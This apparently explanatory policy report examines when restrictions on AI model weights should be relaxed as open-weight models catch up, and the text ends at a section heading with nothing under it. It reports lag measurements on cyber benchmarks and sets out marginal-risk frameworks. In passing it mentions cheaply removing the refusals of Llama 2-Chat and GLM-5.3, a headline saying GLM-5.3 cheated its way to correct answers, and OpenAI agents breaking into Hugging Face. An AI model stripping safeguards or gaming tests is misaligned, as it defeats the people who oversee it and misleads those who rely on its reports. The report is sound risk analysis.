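# When restrictions on AI model weights should be relaxed as open-weight models catch up

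## What is a restricted tier for model weights, and why might it expire?

A restricted tier for model weights is a rule about who may hold a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and change the model. A developer that puts a hazardous model in a restricted tier gives the weights only to approved holders, or to nobody. The aim is to prevent people from misusing the model to, for example, make a pathogen or break into a network.

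Whether this works depends partly on what other laboratories publish, which the developer can't control. Open-weight models have tended to follow closed ones by months or a couple of years. Once anybody can download a comparable model elsewhere, the restriction still shuts out honest users but does much less to stop dishonest ones, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it.

### Weights and the ladder of access

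Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. A closed model stays with the company that built it, and outsiders usually reach it through an online service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

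An open-weight release makes a model's weights public, but it may not be open source in the full sense. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves "fully open" for releases that include the source code, training data and documentation along with the weights. Many developers publish only the weights. The weights matter most in determining who can misuse a model, because nobody needs the training data to run a finished model or to retrain it for a new purpose.

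*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. For the control of weights, these reduce to four tiers. Staged release is not a separate tier because it is a timetable for moving between levels. Hosted access and a programming interface form one tier, since both leave the weights with the developer. Fully open release and public download form another, since both make the weights available to everyone. "Downloadable" also covers a separate tier, in which the developer offers the download only to people it has approved.

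| Release tier | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The developer | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Access through a service | The developer | Monitor use, limit it, cut off users, update or withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Approved holders | The developer and the people it has approved | Refuse new applicants, hold existing ones to their terms | Meta's Llama 2 |
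| Public download | Anyone | Publish a newer version and hope people switch | BigScience's BLOOM |

Models can move between tiers. OpenAI released GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in four sizes over nine months, and anyone could download it by the time Solaiman wrote. In this report, "re-tiering" means any such move, and "lowering a tier" means moving to fewer restrictions.

### How a gated repository works, and who can remove the gate

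The approved-holders tier already exists in a modest form on Hugging Face, the website where developers most often publish open models. Most of its models have no gate, so anyone can download them without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Developers can add a gate by turning on access requests in the settings of the model's page.

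Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how users request access. A user logs in, opens the model's page and agrees to share a username and email address with the model's author. The author can add further questions, such as the user's country or intended use. By default, the system then approves the request automatically, so gating may do no more than record who downloaded the model. If the author chooses manual approval, the request waits until the author accepts or rejects it. Approval applies to individuals, never to whole organisations, and the author can withdraw it at any time without notice.

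Some model authors ask applicants for more than a name. In a forum thread titled *Gated Models*, a maintainer of medical models from Stanford's Shah Lab describes an application form that includes proof of ethics training, and complains that the website has no way to tell rejected applicants what they got wrong. A restricted tier for hazardous models would need much more, starting with a check that applicants are who they claim to be.

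The gate is a setting on the author's own page, so the author can remove it without outside approval. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* explains that when an organisation puts several models behind a single gate, its administrators manage that gate. Hugging Face mentions access to early research models "before the wider release" as a common reason for gating, so it expects many gates to be removed eventually, but it sets no date or condition for removing them.

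Hugging Face also seems to have no written rule for changing a model's tier. Its guidance on gating contains none, and its *Moderation* page covers reporting content and blocking users. The powers it describes mostly tighten access. In a 2023 ethics newsletter, the company listed what it would consider when its community flags a model as high-risk: making the model less visible, asking the author to make it private, gating it, or disabling access. The enforcement measures in its April 2025 content policy, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, range from asking for changes to suspending the account, and do not include loosening a gate. Other hubs may have such rules. On Hugging Face, a gate stays up until the model's author removes it, even if someone publishes an equally capable model on the same hub.

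### What decides a tier in *Beyond the Binary*

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that a model's openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. In their view, ideology, precedent and commercial pressure decide too many releases now. The report is dated July 2025 and came out as a preprint in February 2026.

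They divide assessment among several bodies. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would develop the risk thresholds and testing methods. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help describe what misuse would look like. One tool is the safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to the evidence for them. The authors eventually want formal international standards, but they think standards bodies move too slowly to wait for.

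What a developer may do then depends on the result:

- Most systems could remain open to everyone.
- A frontier model that exceeds the thresholds but offers a clear scientific benefit could go to credentialed researchers only, through a verified-access programme. The authors' precedents are biomedical archives such as the UK Biobank, which vet the researchers who apply for data.
- Other users could work with a model inside a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them experiment without touching the raw weights.
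- Some models might fit no safe tier of openness, and most of the world would then go without them. The authors accept this as a natural consequence of a robust policy.

The report only briefly discusses changing a tier later. It notes that tiered frameworks "can also evolve" and gives the example that better tracing, watermarking or provenance records might one day make it safer to release more capable models. In that example, improved safeguards are what could lower a tier. The proposal has no numbered tiers or review date, and it does not address what should happen to a restricted model when an open-weight rival catches up.

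That gap is curious, because Özcan and colleagues describe a case of an open-weight model catching up. In 2025 the American company Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published an open-weight model, R1, whose May 2025 update scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues take this as a reason for common standards, so that one company cannot freely publish what another holds back as dangerous. One could also conclude from the same two models that withholding Opus 4's weights no longer achieved much. The benchmark scores can't settle which conclusion is right, because they measured general ability and, as Özcan and colleagues point out, do not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed tests for weapons risk.

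A later proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), allows slightly more movement between tiers. It sorts systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Each system is scored on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record, and it gets the highest tier that any of these indicates. A system not yet shown to be safe may go provisionally into the next tier up until its developer supplies the evidence. The proposal also calls for an independent body to certify the tiers, whereas Hugging Face leaves the matter to the model's author.

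Any such scheme has to deal with a conflict between relative and absolute standards. Toh and Jain describe the top tier as holding systems "at or near the frontier". Read literally, this is a relative standard, and a model could drop out of the tier when newer models overtake it, even though its abilities are unchanged. Its restrictions would then lapse automatically. But Toh and Jain also say that tests for dangerous capabilities should dominate the line between the top two tiers. This standard is absolute, because a model that gives real help to a bomb-maker gives the same help three years later. Restrictions based on it would stay for as long as the danger lasts, whatever else people can download by then.

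### Why publishing weights is a one-way step

A developer can lower a tier at any time, but it cannot reliably raise it again after publishing the weights, because it no longer controls the copies. Özcan and colleagues say there is "no undo button."

A developer that runs a model as a service can watch for abuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain point out that it loses all these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also cheaply remove the model's trained-in refusals. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Legal terms are a weak substitute for these controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues repeat an account that people in China used them for military purposes anyway.

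Deleting the original does not help much either. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), an author who makes a repository public gives every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to its contents, and the company does not delete other users' copies if the author later closes the account. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removed at least 50,000 models built to imitate real people. Copies of such models then turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

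The largest loss of control on the ladder may come before full publication, when a developer goes from offering a model as a service to giving its weights to the first outside holder. A model behind a service can also leak, as Stable Diffusion's weights did in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. But in the approved-holders tier, the developer hands over the file deliberately. If a gated repository's author revokes someone's approval, that person can no longer download the model from the page but keeps any copy they already have. Solaiman called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable systems because researchers share things with one another, though she still thought it a useful barrier.

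This gives developers some reason to wait when in doubt. Restricting a model for six months too long deprives the public of six months of benefits, but the developer can release the weights at any time, whereas it cannot undo publishing them too early.

The argument for waiting has two limits. First, waiting can do harm, including to defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack, so it used open-weight models to investigate, according to CBS News. Second, the argument weakens as rivals catch up. Publication is irreversible, but the decision should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, publishing another adds much less risk. Without this second limit, the argument would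 justify keeping every restriction forever.

### One model, from restriction to decision

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron in January. In worst-case testing, engineers remove its safeguards, train it further to strengthen its hazardous skills, and measure what a determined misuser could get from it. Heron proves very good at finding flaws in the software that runs water plants, better than any model the public can download. The developer gives the weights only to thirty vetted security teams. For now, the restriction reduces the risk of an attack, because an attacker who can't get Heron has nothing as good.

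In November an unrelated laboratory publishes the weights of a model called Plover, which does about as well as Heron on the same tests. The attacker downloads Plover. A small water company that wants to run Heron on its own machines to look for security holes in its systems still has to apply and wait.

The developer could now publish Heron, approve many more holders, or leave things as they are. The right choice depends largely on how good the comparison is. Heron may be more capable in chemistry than Plover, in which case publishing it would add a new danger to the old one. Plover may also do worse than Heron against a real plant, despite matching it on the test. The developer can wait and publish a week later if the comparison was right, but it cannot take Heron back if it publishes and the comparison was wrong. Still, nothing in the example so far requires anyone to consider the question,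 in November or later.

Three kinds of rule would change that:

- **Delayed release:** in January the developer commits to publishing Heron's weights after a fixed period or a stated event, such as eighteen months or the arrival of an open-weight equal.
- **Periodic review:** a named body re-examines Heron at regular intervals, and the restriction stands until that body changes it.
- **Sunset rule:** the restriction ends on a date fixed in January unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

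The same reviewers might consider the same evidence under periodic review and under a sunset rule. But if they never meet, Heron stays restricted under periodic review, while a sunset rule ends the restriction on the set date, whether or not Plover has matched Heron.

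## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

In the Heron example, an open-weight rival took ten months to catch up. Real rivals in 2026 have mostly been faster. On hacking tests, the leading open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by roughly four to seven months. In August, one of these open-weight models came close to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model whose hacking ability had prompted international warnings in April. The lag depends heavily on the test, though, and none of the measurements below covers biology.

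### How evaluators measure a lag

To measure a capability lag, an evaluator chooses a set of tasks and runs an open-weight model on them. The evaluator then looks for the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and subtracts one release date from the other. On a personal site that tracks the lag, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

gap = D − T

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score or a higher one.

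The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the British government's cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released on 5 February. The gap between the two releases is 131 days, or 4.3 months, which matches the figure for this pair in Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research.

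The estimated lag depends on how closely an evaluator requires an open-weight model to match a closed one, and that choice can change the answer by months. Import AI places DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5 on the same tasks. The lag is five months if being comparable to Opus 4.5 is enough, but more than eight months, counting back to GPT-5, if the open-weight model has to do at least as well as the closed one.

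The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held the weights back for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A decision about restricted weights should use the date the weights were released, because nobody could download the model before then. Closed developers may have a model for some time before they announce it, so counting from the announcement can make the lag look shorter than it was.

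### The UK AI Security Institute's study of July 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways and compared them with earlier closed models.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks in skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. AISI graded 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and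 this held at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to work through 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled.

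AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse on the network, finishing behind Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag there was therefore at least seven months. The headline figure thus describes the best open-weight model at the time, which is the relevant one for judging what an attacker can download.

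For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence is fairly thin. The 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has only summarised, and the 2026 figures are based on two models. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has few network simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

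The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so real costs may differ. A low price partly makes up for a low success rate, because the money for one Opus run buys about 70 runs of V4-Pro, but extra runs don't help with a step that the cheaper model never completes.

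AISI lists several limits of its study. It made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The study covers only hacking, and AISI says readers cannot draw inferences about other capabilities from it. AISI also declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

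### Why a general index gives a different answer

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models in general ability. They measured ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model so far and counted the time since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

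Edwards and Emberson used a generous definition of catching up. They recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted a closed model as matched if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. They also measured the gap in ability on any given day, which averaged eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

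In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the general lag at three months, averaged over the period since January 2023. On these figures, the general lag has grown slightly while AISI's hacking lag has shrunk. The periods don't match well enough to support a firm conclusion. Both trends could be real, though, because a general index averages over many skills, and a developer can gain quickly in one while falling behind in the rest.

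Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why four months may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune models more aggressively to public benchmarks. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their best models, so the index can't include them.

The measured lag for a single model, GLM-5.2, varies by a factor of two:

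| Evaluator | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index of general ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI | Hacking tests | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The two estimates of general ability differ by more than two months, and so do the hacking estimates, so a rule that refers to "the lag" would have to name the test. The lag also varies across other models and skills. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI's estimate for narrow hacking tasks was five months. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

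### Kimi K3 in July 2026

A month after GLM-5.2, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service, with the weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July.

They used the same 32-step network attack and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

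| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | Average steps on the network, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The evaluators concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

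The two institutes did not give a lag in months, but older scores on the same network allow a rough estimate. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that in April Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3 averaged 17, just past Opus 4.6, which was about five and a half months old when K3's weights were due for release. That lag is within AISI's range of four to seven months. By then, however, the leading closed models were getting more than eleven steps further. Closed models had improved so quickly since February that a typical lag in months meant a very large difference in ability.

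UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few benchmarks, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison reflects the models' full abilities rather than what ordinary customers can get. Irregular, a company that studies the security of AI models, reached a similar ranking. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified success on the company's harder set of challenges.

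### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

In building exploits, probably yes. For long attacks on whole networks, the evidence is weaker and points the other way.

Early in the summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep thought Mythos stood out for turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and he saw no open-weight rival to it at that task. He did say, in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common kind of access-control flaw. According to the same article, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within six to twelve months.

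One, GLM-5.3, arrived sooner. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, in late August. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits on its own. Kumari (2026) gives the scores in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

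Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, which gives it a reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but others have reached similar conclusions. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Counting back from August, that puts it level with the leading US systems of around April. Lambert (2026), who ran no tests of his own, considers many of the warnings about open-weight models exaggerated in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he too accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the Mythos threshold.

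Epoch's figures point to a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matches the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking benchmarks. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview on that index.

Irregular's tests of longer attacks also leave room for doubt. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multistage scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had begun seeing this kind of progress in closed models in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate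 assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, memorised code played some part. A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot changes to it, so such a test overstates the model's skill at finding new flaws. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so it is hard to say whether memorisation lengthens or shortens the measured lag.

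"The Mythos level" has also risen. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in three of ten runs. A later version completed it in six, and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 is even further ahead. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported scores of 54.4% for its GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In a six-hour test on another benchmark, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

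These results, the latest of which date from the end of October 2026, suggest that anyone can now download a model that writes exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview did in April. They don't show that such a model can match Mythos Preview's ability to take over a network.

### What a lag in months leaves out

Early tests may overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Evaluators usually test an open-weight model soon after its release, with standard tools, but users can keep improving it for as long as they like. Dennison found that the largest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around a model, which selects the code to examine and directs the model to likely weak points, rather than from the choice of model. When Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals, the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Tuning to public benchmarks,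 however, tends to make the lag look smaller than it is.

People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Even Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 320 gigabytes, many times the memory of a gaming graphics card. Flash therefore won't run on a typical home computer, but people can still use it by renting a server or paying for a hosted copy. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known flaws and had it combine them into a working browser exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

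Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can speed up a developer's progress. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its models' public answers contain little about hacking to copy. If this unproven explanation is right, the lag depends partly on closed developers' access rules, and skills they keep out of public services should spread more slowly. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against relying on that, since it came close to Mythos Preview within five months even though Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

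**Jumps at the frontier.** In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking ability of leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Nobody can infer from past lags how long open-weight models will take to match a jump like that. Until one does, an evaluator can give only a minimum lag, which grows each day. An average of completed catch-ups also leaves out the levels that open-weight models haven't reached, which may be the hardest. The lag can also end abruptly. In late July the leading open-weight models had not taken a single ExploitBench flaw to arbitrary code execution, and about five weeks later the public could download GLM-5.3.

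None of these evaluations measures a lag in biology. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 compares the model's overall and hacking abilities with those of closed models. The report's safeguard tests measure how well GLM-5.2 resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals, not what it can do. Applying the four-to-seven-month figure to biology would be a guess, since the lag varies so much even among tests of hacking. Anyone who wants to lower a model's tier because open-weight rivals have caught up in biology would first have to measure whether that is true.

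## When does a comparable open model make a restriction pointless?

Once anyone can download Plover, restricting Heron does less to stop attackers, but it may still help. Some attackers may not know about Plover or may lack the hardware to run it, and others could do more damage with both models than with either alone. The restriction becomes pointless only if publishing Heron would leave the total risk about the same. Similar test scores are only part of the evidence for that.

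### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For a decision about a single model, this becomes

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

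Everything else stays the same on both sides, including the other open-weight models that people can download today.

The "risk without it" is the baseline. For Heron, the baseline is a world that already contains Plover. If the developer compared Heron's release with a world without AI, it would count attacks that people can already carry out with Plover and overstate the release's risk. AI developers use different baselines, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, so two companies can report different marginal risks for the same model.

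A percentage increase in risk can mislead too. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A low marginal risk also doesn't mean the total risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable.

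### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They apply the steps to automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses software to search other software for flaws.

| Step | What the assessor does | Finding for automated vulnerability detection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | Names the misuse, the method and the likely culprits | Individual hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit |
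| 2. Existing risk | Describes the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already had tools that feed a program odd inputs until it breaks, and they need only one flaw |
| 3. Existing defences | Lists what already limits the harm | Layered security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Looks for harm beyond steps 2 and 3 | No known case of a misuser succeeding with an open-weight model |
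| 5. Ease of defending | Asks how defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | States what could change the answer | Defenders must keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but some of their assessment is now out of date. GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits in tests, so a lack of known cases is no longer very reassuring. Their assumption about defenders also looks weaker, because finding a flaw is often quicker than fixing it everywhere. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a patch protects people only after someone has checked it and rolled it out.

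The framework also needs a small change before anyone can use it to re-tier a model. Kapoor and colleagues were assessing open-weight models as a class, so their second and third steps describe a world without any. For a decision about Heron, those steps should include Plover and every other model people can already download. The framework allows this change, since Kapoor and colleagues say that an assessor can use other baselines.

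Kapoor and colleagues reached a different answer when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models considerable, even though people had long been able to make such images with Photoshop. Photoshop was a poor substitute because it took more skill. Once someone had adapted a model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill could use it, and many image models could run on a phone or laptop.

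Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies hadn't by themselves shown an increase in marginal risk, though their findings weren't necessarily wrong. The framework also has limits, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Three conditions for unchanged misuse risk

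Some AI companies' safety policies allow them to loosen their safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of these policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue that even if the two models are equally capable, loosening safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold. The argument also applies to publishing weights, which removes most of the safeguards a developer controls.

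A comparable open model makes a restriction pointless only if misusers know about it. Williams and colleagues call this condition questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. A misuser may also choose a famous model over a more capable one that few people have heard of. A model published by a well-known developer may therefore reach people whom the rival did not. This is less of a concern when the rival is GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability made the news.

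For a restriction to be pointless, misusers must also be able to switch easily to the comparable open model. Williams and colleagues think misusers usually can, but rate this condition questionable too, since some models need more computing power or are harder to set up. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3, according to Commey. If a restricted model of equal ability could run on one processor, publishing its weights would help many people who can download Kimi K3 but can't run it.

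The last condition is that misusers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, because models often have different strengths. Heron and Plover might have the same average score even though Heron is better at finding flaws and Plover is better at exploiting them. An attacker could then do more with both models than with either alone.

These ratings are judgements. Williams and colleagues didn't measure how often each condition holds, and they say the list may be incomplete. Still, the list shows why an equally able open model isn't enough to make a restriction pointless. A simple example can show how much the conditions matter.

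### An example with 100 would-be misusers

Suppose 100 people want to attack a water company. If Heron stays restricted, 80 of them will use Plover and the other 20 won't, because they don't know about it or can't run it. Each person who uses Plover has a 5% chance of success, and nobody succeeds without a model. The expected number of successful attacks is therefore 80 × 5% = 4.

The developer then publishes Heron, and all 100 people use it. The table shows what happens if Heron is only as good as Plover, and what happens if it gives each attacker an 8% chance of success.

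| | Heron equals Plover (5%) | Heron is better (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks without the release | 4 | 4 |
| Expected attacks with the release | 5 | 8 |
| Added by the 20 newcomers | 1 | 1.6 |
| Added by the 80 who had Plover | 0 | 2.4 |
| Marginal risk | 1 | 4 |

In general,

marginal risk = (newcomers × h) + (existing users × (h − p))

where h is the chance of success with Heron and p is the chance with Plover. When the models are equal, the second part is zero and only the newcomers add risk. When Heron is better, everyone who already had Plover becomes more dangerous as well.

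Misjudging whether two models are equal can therefore distort the risk estimate more than misjudging the number of newcomers. If reviewers expect 10 newcomers and get 20, they underestimate the risk of releasing an equal model by half an attack. If they think Heron is equal when it is better, they underestimate the risk by three attacks. If the 80 existing users could raise their chance of success from 5% to 6% by combining two equal models, the release would add another 0.8 attacks.

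Commey gives a more general formula for the case of equal models:

added capability = q × (1 − a)

Here q is how useful the model is to a person, and a is the chance that they would already have an adequate substitute by a given date. In the example a is 0.8, so the release adds 0.2q per person. If people find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, then a = 1 − e^(−λt) after t years. At 0.95 per year, the rate Commey assumes for sophisticated attackers, a is 61% after one year and 85% after two. Commey chose this rate as an illustration and did not estimate it from data.

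The value of a varies between kinds of attacker. A state agency may be almost certain to have a substitute, so the release adds little to what the agency can do. A casual attacker who uses whatever is easiest may have almost no chance of finding one, so the release adds nearly the full value of q. An assessor should therefore estimate the 80/20 split separately for each kind of attacker. Commey's formula treats a substitute as either adequate or not, so it doesn't capture the extra risk from a better model.

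### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

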